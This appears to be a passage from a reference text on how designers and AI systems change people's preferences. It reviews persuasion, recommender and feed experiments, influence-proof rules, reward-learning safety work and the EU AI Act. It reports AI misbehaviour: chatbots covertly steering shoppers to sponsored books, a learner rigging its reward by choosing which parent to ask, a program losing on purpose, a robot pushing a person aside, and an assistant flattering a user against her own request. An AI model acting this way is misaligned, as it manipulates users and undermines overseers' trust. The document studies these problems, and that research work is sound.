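Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could decide a real sale, the second through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Students with numbers above the median stated values 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

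Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, so their comparisons were orderly even though their money values were arbitrary. This suggests that anchors (the irrelevant starting numbers) are a bigger problem for auctions, which turn money values into prices, than for votes, which use only rankings.

In a later experiment in the same paper, 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid in an auction for the chance to earn money by listening to an unpleasant noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bidding honestly is the best strategy in this auction, as it is in a second-price auction. Beforehand, the experimenters had asked some groups whether they would hypothetically listen for 10 cents, and other groups whether they would for $1. The average payment was 8 cents in the first groups and 59 cents in the second. Over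 nine rounds, the bids within each group grew closer together, but the two sets of groups did not converge.

It's less clear that the anchors changed how people felt about the noise. In another experiment, the anchors were the social security numbers of 90 students. Those with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and those with low numbers $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, the anchor made no significant difference. Both groups seem to have disliked the noise equally, even though they wanted different amounts of money to hear it.

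The students may not have had a settled valuation to begin with. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers report that some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. In such cases the designer gives people a type they did not have before.

Attempts to repeat the anchoring results have often found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) found no effect in a large sample when the anchor for a bottle of wine was obviously random. However, a 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine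 Sedikides found a moderate effect overall. Anchors can therefore change honest reports, but a designer can't count on them to more than triple those reports, as one might expect from the keyboard figures.

### Altered recommendations

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether false star ratings change what students will pay for songs. The students named prices from 0 to 99 cents under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. In the first experiment, the stars beside each song were random, though they looked like personal recommendations. In the second, the researchers raised or lowered a real recommender system's predictions. In the third, students had to listen to a sample of each song just before pricing it.

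According to the paper's appendix, each false star raised the price students would pay for a song by about 3.5 cents in the first experiment, 2.2 cents in the second and 2.0 cents in the third. Students would pay about 6 to 9 cents more for a song if the system really predicted they would rate it one star higher than another. So a false star raised the price by between a quarter and a little over half as much as a real one.

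If the stars had affected students only by giving them information about songs they didn't know, listening to the songs should have removed the effect. It didn't, which is some evidence that the stars affected more than beliefs. But students who were unsure of their own taste may have treated a high rating as evidence that they would like the song. They also had little reason to state their valuations precisely, because if every price from 1 to 99 cents is equally likely, overstating a valuation by 3.5 cents costs less than a tenth of a cent on average.

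False predicted ratings also affect the ratings people give after watching or listening to something. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments with television shows, films, songs and jokes. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. If a system predicts five stars for a show that a viewer would otherwise have given three, he gives it about 3.7, and the system records this as his independent opinion. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings, and none removed the effect. Lists of recommended items without ratings had no discernible effect. Most of these studies measured only immediate effects, so it isn't known how long the shift lasts.

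Recommendations may affect choices less than prices do. In 2016, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli had 1,107 people, nearly all university students, listen to ten old songs and download up to two, using a budget the experimenters provided. *Songs of a Future Past* reports that star ratings, download counts and personal recommendations had essentially no effect on which songs people chose, but that a song's position on the screen did have an effect. Participants could listen to all ten songs, so they had little need of advice.

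In a field experiment on MovieLens, a film site with thousands of options, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* found that recommending a film increased viewing more than just making people aware of it did, partly because recommendations changed people's beliefs about films they hadn't seen. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues gave some of about 900,000 Spotify users podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and gave the others podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. The personalized recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29 per cent. They also affected what people listened to in parts of the app outside the experiment. Users could have been starting to develop new tastes, or just going back to podcasts they had discovered.

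### Shopping with an AI assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
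|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no bias count as zero in the last column. Conversation alone made little difference, but sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce these choices.

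This large effect on choice doesn't show that the participants' tastes changed. To test how much participants valued their books, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But a reader might value several thrillers at about $1.20 each and be almost indifferent between them. A chatbot could then steer her to the sponsored one without raising its value to her. If she would otherwise have valued the sponsored book at less than a dollar, the chatbot would have had to raise her valuation for her to keep it. The results fit either explanation, and an offer at a single price can't show how much a valuation changed.

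Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. About a third of participants in the persuasion groups had initially kept the book, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The rest may have endorsed their choice, or they may not have thought it worth reconsidering for a dollar.

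The chatbots' most effective tactic seems to have been making the unsponsored books sound worse. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the unsponsored ones or described them without enthusiasm. The chatbots rarely made things up outright. The link between tactics and choices is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in response to each shopper.

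### Political conversations

Most research on AI persuasion measures political attitudes. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Among those who initially disagreed, the shift was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce shifts of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

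Only some of these shifts would change a vote. Someone whose support for a policy falls from 75 to 66 still votes for it, while a fall from 54 to 45 would probably change their vote. So an average shift of nine points doesn't mean that nine voters in a hundred switch sides.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested whether conversations with an AI model changed people's attitudes to candidates during real campaigns. In the United States, about 2,300 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. All participants knew that the AI would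 try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The results don't show what happens when people don't expect persuasion or when they can leave.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in text conversations than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions.

The effects fade only partly. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A summary of the election experiments reports that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Some changes in belief last longer. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect had not shrunk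 two months later.

### Information, pressure and personal details

Much of a model's persuasiveness seems to come from making factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than supplying facts. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that, in the election experiments, a model told not to make factual claims became substantially less persuasive.

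This suggests that many of these attitude changes began as changes of belief. Someone who turns against a tax because a chatbot says it costs jobs may care about jobs just as much as before. As with the covered painting, we can judge the influence by what they would think if they knew the truth. This matters because some of the claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

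The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information slightly increased its share of false claims, but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Still, counting claims can't show that people weighed them. Some participants may have been impressed that the model always had more to say.

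People also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), Americans who held economic misconceptions discussed them with ChatGPT. Warning them that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect on their beliefs by roughly a quarter. This protects people only if they realize that a source is biased, which few of the shoppers did.

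Tailoring political messages to the person added little to their persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to people's views and backgrounds, and gained 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The main exception is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, it was not significantly better than a human.

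Personal data may be more useful for deciding what to offer people than how to argue with them. Spotify's recommendations worked because it used people's music tastes to pick podcasts they were likely to enjoy. A model assigned to defend a tax can only choose its arguments. A designer who can choose both the offer and the arguments, and who knows which people are easiest to influence, could gain much more from personal data than these persuasion experiments suggest.

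### Writing assistants and mediators

An AI system can change people's attitudes without arguing with them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. They were more likely to take that side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Accepting suggestions just to save effort might explain what they wrote in their posts, but it wouldn't explain their survey answers.

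In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with about 2,600 participants, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes on issues such as the death penalty. Warning people about the bias beforehand didn't prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards didn't reverse it. Both teams measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so the results could partly reflect participants' wish to stay consistent with what they had just written.

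AI can also take part in a discussion without moving anyone towards a particular side. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired people who disagreed about gun control and gave some of them an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side changed its position on policy. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of a group's common ground, had more effect on attitudes. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, groups were less divided after using it. The gun control assistant only helped people say what they already thought, while the Habermas Machine gave everyone the same text to consider.

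### Weeks and months of a changed feed

Experiments on social media feeds last longer than a conversation and take place in people's ordinary lives. In a three-month study before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the usual ranked ones. The study covered more than 20,000 users on each platform. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In a parallel study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including political polarization.

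These results count against the idea that a ranked feed steadily changes anyone who uses it. But most participants had already been using ranked feeds for years. If a feed had changed their attitudes in 2015, removing it for three months in 2020 might not have changed them back.

An experiment on X supports this concern. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on several issues in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off. So the ranking could have a lasting effect through whom users chose to follow, even if turning it off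 for a few weeks had no apparent effect.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing more or fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents changed how people felt about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is an attitude towards people, and it may matter in a vote only if it affects how someone ranks the candidates.

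The closest thing to a long-term test of valuations is a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020). It used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to measure how much Facebook users would have to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do so. Afterwards, this group demanded less than the control group to stay off for another four weeks, and continued to use Facebook less. They may have lost a habit, or learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected. Either way, a procedure that rewards truthful answers had recorded a value that apparently depended partly on past use of Facebook.

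### Deployed chatbots

Unlike feeds, chatbots respond to what people tell them about their lives. Researchers at Anthropic (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to look for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 1 in 2,100 had severe potential to distort a user's value judgements, for example by telling the user who was right in a relationship. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations higher. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even such rare cases could affect many of them. But the researchers measured only the potential for distortion within a conversation, and didn't know what users had valued before or whether it changed.

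Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran month-long experiments with about 3,500 people, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The relationship-seeking versions were appealing at first, but over the weeks their appeal declined while signs of attachment to them grew. This is close to what economists mean by a habit, and it is a problem for designers who treat continued use as proof that people like a product.

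### From one conversation to years of use

Short experiments may overstate the effects of AI in ordinary life. Researchers pay people to listen to one side, usually without an opponent to reply, and measure the results within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Shoppers may also resist more when spending hundreds of dollars of their own money than when choosing a free e-book.

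But these experiments may understate the effects of using a system for years. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real shop might promote the books it could most easily persuade each customer to buy. A deployed system can also learn from its failures. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among a small open model's possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

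Knowing how much of a shift fades in the first month is not enough to predict the long-run effect of repeated conversations. Suppose someone has a conversation every month, each one moves them by 10 points, and 40 per cent of that shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, their attitude eventually stays between about 7 and 17 points from where it started. But if the remaining 4 points are permanent, the lasting shift after a year is 48 points. Real conversations would probably also have less effect as the person ran out of new arguments. Distinguishing these patterns would take several follow-ups of people who keep using the system, because a single follow-up after a month is consistent with both.

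## Rules that limit the designer's influence

Since nobody knows how far years of use can move people, an institution might prefer a rule under which moving them achieves nothing. Call a rule influence-proof if the designer can't change its outcome by changing what participants want. If R(T) again stands for the profiles the designer can reach from the present profile T, the requirement is

f(S) = f(T) for every profile T in the domain and every S in R(T).

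Strategy-proofness keeps participants from gaining by misreporting their types. Influence-proofness similarly keeps the designer from gaining by altering those types. The following derivation of what must be given up for influence-proofness is original to this reference.

### The price of influence-proofness

If the designer can turn any profile into any other, an influence-proof rule must produce the same outcome at every profile. An example is the rule that always spends $40,000 on the garden, whatever the committee wants. Such a rule is also strategy-proof, because no report affects the outcome.

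If the designer can influence only some preferences, the rule can respond to the rest. Suppose the chair of the garden committee can influence only the members who want $20,000 and $30,000. A rule that takes the median of the other three members' ideal amounts selects $60,000, and the chair can't change that. The rule is strategy-proof for all five members, but two of them have lost their say because the chair can influence them.

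Weak influence over everybody restricts the choice of rule as much as unlimited influence does. Suppose the chair can shift each member's ideal by at most $1,000. The outcome must then be the same whether a member wants $40,000 or $41,000. The guarantee must also hold if the member wanted $41,000 to begin with, so the outcome must be the same at $42,000, and so on. These small steps connect every profile to every other, so again only a constant rule is influence-proof. In general, an influence-proof rule must ignore any difference that a chain of possible influences could create.

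The committee can avoid this result by requiring only that the outcome move no further than the largest shift in any member's ideal outcome. The median rule meets this weaker requirement, but majority voting between two options does not.

Auctions are harder to protect because they set prices. In Wu's model, influence multiplies every bidder's value by the same factor, so the same person still values the painting most. In a second-price auction, influence therefore changes the price but not the winner. Suppose we want a strategy-proof auction in which neither changes. In any strategy-proof auction without a lottery, Ann wins when her bid exceeds some threshold that depends on Ben's bid, and she pays that much more if she wins than if she loses. If influence doubles both values, the threshold must double to keep the winner the same, but it must not change if the payments are to stay the same.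 The threshold must then be zero, so that Ann always wins, or so high that she never does. If the seller can choose any factor, the bids can't affect who gets the painting.

### Learning without steering the answer

A cheaper approach lets outcomes depend on preferences but removes an AI system's reason to interfere with them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a system that learns its reward function from people while already acting on it. They call the learning process unriggable if, after any history h, the expected reward function

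E[R | h, π]

is the same for every policy π the system might follow. The system can't then push the learning, on average, towards a reward that is easier to earn.

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Facts about the world then determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the system only finds out which world it is in. If μ is a possible world,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

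In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

- If both parents would give the same answer, with either answer equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
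- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. Asking either parent gives an even chance of "banker", but when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent, and would ask the mother even if doing so cost a point under either career, because 9 is more than 1.

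Unriggability alone still allows strange behaviour. Suppose a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that the reward will be for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program chooses to be rewarded for its opponent's win, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

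A riggable system may also avoid asking. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the system had that information. But it gave the two careers equal weight as long as it asked neither parent, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

Their remedy is to base the system's instructions on a counterfactual. A system told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. Tampering with the envelope gains it nothing if developers instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written had the system never been switched on. Similarly, a seller's AI system that served the values Ann and Ben would have had without it would gain nothing by raising Ben's.

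This requires developers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking". Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the system is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. So if people keep the ability to correct a system later, they also give it a chance to influence them.

The remedy also protects only what the system learns, so a system that served Derek's uninfluenced wish to be a poet could still push him into a life he would hate. The remedy further assumes that the system sincerely pursues whatever reward it learns. The residents who read the council's stadium study learned about a fact that the council couldn't alter, so their learning met the stronger condition. The council still doubled the approval rate, because it wanted approval rather than whatever was best for the residents.

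### Ignoring gains that come through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a more general approach. They divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, for example. When the system evaluates an action a, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part Z had developed as it would have under some default action ā:

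score of a = expected reward with action a and with Z as it would be under ā.

Suppose the moderate reader in the earlier news site example would have stayed moderate by default. A path-specific objective then scores each article by how often she clicks on that kind of article as a moderate, which is 0.3 for partisan articles and 0.5 for ordinary ones. These scores stay the same however many partisan articles she has seen. The system shows her ordinary articles because changing her preferences would not raise its score.

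The objective lets a system respond to changes it didn't seek. In an example from the paper, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into the river. The path-specific robot takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short one. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

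The method relies on a test from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses causal diagrams. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The path-specific objective cuts every such path through the delicate part. *Agent Incentives* notes that mechanism design researchers have had little interest in causal relationships of this kind.

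Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence. Suppose the moderate reader clicked on 55 per cent of partisan articles instead of 30. The site would show her those articles to get her present clicks, and she would still become a partisan. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The method slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' interests, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

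The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand pressure from many sides, but they concede that stability is hard to prove.

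The score is also difficult to measure. After a month of different articles, a reader's loyalty to the site and her tastes have both changed, and each has affected the other. To calculate the score, a developer needs to know how the reader would behave with the new loyalty and the old tastes, but no experiment can put her in that position. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the system is supposed to maximize. Developers can calculate it in a simulation, but the result's accuracy depends on how well they have simulated the reader.

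### Judging how the change came about

These methods treat all influence on delicate preferences alike, so they give a system no credit for good teaching. The alignment researcher Nora Ammann has proposed judging a change of values by the process that produced it. On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. If a man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, and keeps going to concerts until he loves it, his change is legitimate. A woman whom a cult conditions to love jazz ends up with the same taste, but her change is not legitimate. If someone comes to love jazz because a recommender system kept suggesting it, the change is in between. They could have closed the app, but they never set out to change, and the app may have been designed to be hard to close.

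Other proposals rely on consent beforehand or endorsement afterwards. All three tests give the right answer in some cases and not in others:

| Test | Teaching a child to read | Therapy an adult asked for | Flattery that makes a user overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person consent beforehand? | No, the child is too young | Yes | No |
| Could the person stop or redirect it? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, but only by noticing it |
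| Does the person endorse it afterwards? | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Most people would accept the first two and object to the third. But education fails the consent test, and flattery passes the endorsement test. The ability to stop is the worst test of the three, since a schoolchild is less able to stop than a flattered user. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and recognizes that parenting and education will be test cases for it.

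Even for adults, consent can conflict with endorsement. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She then endorses what happened, though it would have horrified her when she made the request. Holding people to their initial preferences isn't always right either. A therapy chatbot that did this might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that a patient would otherwise have come to question.

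A better test might be whether people still endorse a change once they know how it came about and who gained from it. An adult who learns how she was taught to read won't give up reading, but a user who learns that a chatbot was trained to win his approval might well discount its praise. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, though, because people hear the explanation after they have already been influenced. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most of the shoppers who had kept an e-book did not change their minds when they learned which books were sponsored. An explanation also influences people, so someone other than the designer should give it.

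An ordinary mechanism can't run any of these tests, because it receives a person's type but not their history. But Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs without a complete theory, since people generally manage to help one another without one.

### Separating the asking from the persuading

Institutions can also limit influence by controlling who collects people's preferences, and when. Suppose Ben deposits his valuation of 80 with a notary before the seller's campaign begins, and the auction uses the deposited bids. Ann then pays 80 however the campaign changes Ben's valuation. The rule is influence-proof against anything that happens after the deposit.

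Ben's deposit also stays the same when he learns something new. If an expert discovers that the painting is a copy, the deposit is far too high. The auction could let Ben revise it after consulting an expert the seller doesn't pay, but that expert could then influence him, and the seller would have a reason to win the expert over. Early reporting also comes too late for someone who has already used the designer's assistant for years.

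A second safeguard is for an independent body to collect the reports and keep them from the designer. It can word the questions neutrally, which matters for people whose answers depend on the wording. Secrecy also makes it harder for the designer to choose whom to influence. Suppose the chair wants the garden committee to spend more, and can persuade one member to want $100,000. If the chair knows everyone's ideal, the chair can be certain of raising the outcome. If the chair has to pick a member at random, the outcome rises only if that member wanted $40,000 or less, which is true of three in five. Secrecy therefore gives the committee only limited protection, and none if the chair can persuade everybody. It would also help Cara, who could safely report that she forms habits easily if the boat's owner never saw her answer.

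A third safeguard is to keep the system from reaching a randomly chosen group. Comparing this group with everyone else shows how much the system has changed people on average. The group could also make the decision. If 1,000 unexposed residents voted on the stadium, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of how the whole town would have voted without the system, and the designer couldn't change it.

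This arrangement depends on the unexposed residents having little contact with the others, because influence spreads through families and offices. If nearly everyone uses AI systems, the few who don't are either unusual to begin with or have to give up something useful. The comparison also measures only how far preferences moved, so a system that taught residents the true cost of the stadium and one that lied about it could produce identical differences.

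### Binding the designer as a player

Economists have already developed a theory of designers who can't be trusted. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) observes that guarantees that participants gain nothing by lying don't cover whoever runs the mechanism. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) apply incentive constraints to the auctioneer as well. They assume the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, as happens with telephone and online bids. In a second-price auction, the auctioneer could then charge a winner who bid $100 a price of $99, whatever the others bid. The winner can't object, because someone else might really have bid $99.

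A deviation from the rules is "safe" if everything each bidder observes always has an innocent explanation of this kind. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation leaves the auctioneer better off than following the rules. Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed for maximum revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three:

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
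|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution, and that only the winner pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent rival bids, but the real bidder might drop out and leave the painting unsold. With the right minimum price, that risk deters the auctioneer.

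*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) reports that a two-round auction can have good versions of all three properties if buyers' values meet a regularity condition. The auction uses cryptography to hide bids until the second round. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that if the seller privately knows her own costs, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction can be. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) questions the assumption that bidders in a first-price auction can commit to paying no more than they bid, since the auctioneer could later make them a new offer through an alias or a delegate.

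None of this covers influence on preferences, because these models treat bidders' types as fixed inputs. If the seller persuades Ben to value the painting at 95, the innocent explanation for charging Ann 95 is true. Persuasion also avoids the risk that makes an ascending auction credible. If Ann drops out at 90 against an invented rival, the painting goes unsold, whereas a persuaded Ben would buy it.

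The closest the theory comes to limiting influence over what people want is "strong credibility", which also rules out profitable safe deviations that the seller arranges jointly with a bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* points out that public announcements can't prove that the seller hasn't contacted someone beforehand. The ascending auction is strongly credible, but a first-price auction may not be, even with public announcements. In these models, however, the seller makes a deal with the bidder without changing the bidder's taste.

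Extending credibility to influence would require adding persuasion to the auctioneer's possible actions and making it unprofitable. The simplest way to make it unprofitable is to reduce the auctioneer's stake in the price. A seller who keeps the whole price gains 15 by persuading Ben to value the painting at 95. An auction house on a 10 per cent commission gains 1.50, and one on a flat fee gains nothing, so a campaign costing 5 would be profitable only for the seller. This works only if the seller can't reach the bidders, so it fails when a company sells its own products through its own AI assistant, because the company is both seller and auction house.

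### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The law can restrict methods of influence directly. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

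Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this as a high threshold with some very subjective elements. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone, although the European Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental results if the company took suitable precautions. Under the guidelines, the ban on subliminal techniques also covers those that shape people's values and opinions. Whether harm is significant depends, under the same guidelines, on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the victims are. The guidelines allow persuasion that appeals to emotion if it is open and accurate.

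The ban would miss many of the cases discussed so far. A chatbot that secretly steers shoppers towards a sponsored novel may well be deceptive, but choosing the wrong novel isn't significant harm. The owner who lends Cara the boat free in June and charges her 99 in July hasn't impaired her ability to make an informed decision, because in July she knows the price, knows her own tastes and wants the boat. The wording fits an AI system that deceives a pensioner out of her savings much better than one that slowly changes what she enjoys. But the ban also counts harm to "another person", so it could in principle protect someone in Ann's position, who pays more because a system manipulated Ben.

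The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* says that the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet some other requirements, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that it did not suspend the existing prohibitions. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the regulation also added two prohibitions, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December.

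The amendment's more relevant change here is to who enforces the ban. The European Union gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The Commission also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. These categories include many of the chatbots and recommender systems most able to influence large numbers of people.

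The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that chatbot providers should prevent harmful manipulation, through measures such as technical safeguards, user controls and restrictions on use. They also let developers experiment with manipulative techniques before release, but not in real-world conditions. Researchers can therefore study in the laboratory how easily people are manipulated, and anyone who wants to prove a system safe would need to know this.

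### What a proof of safety would need

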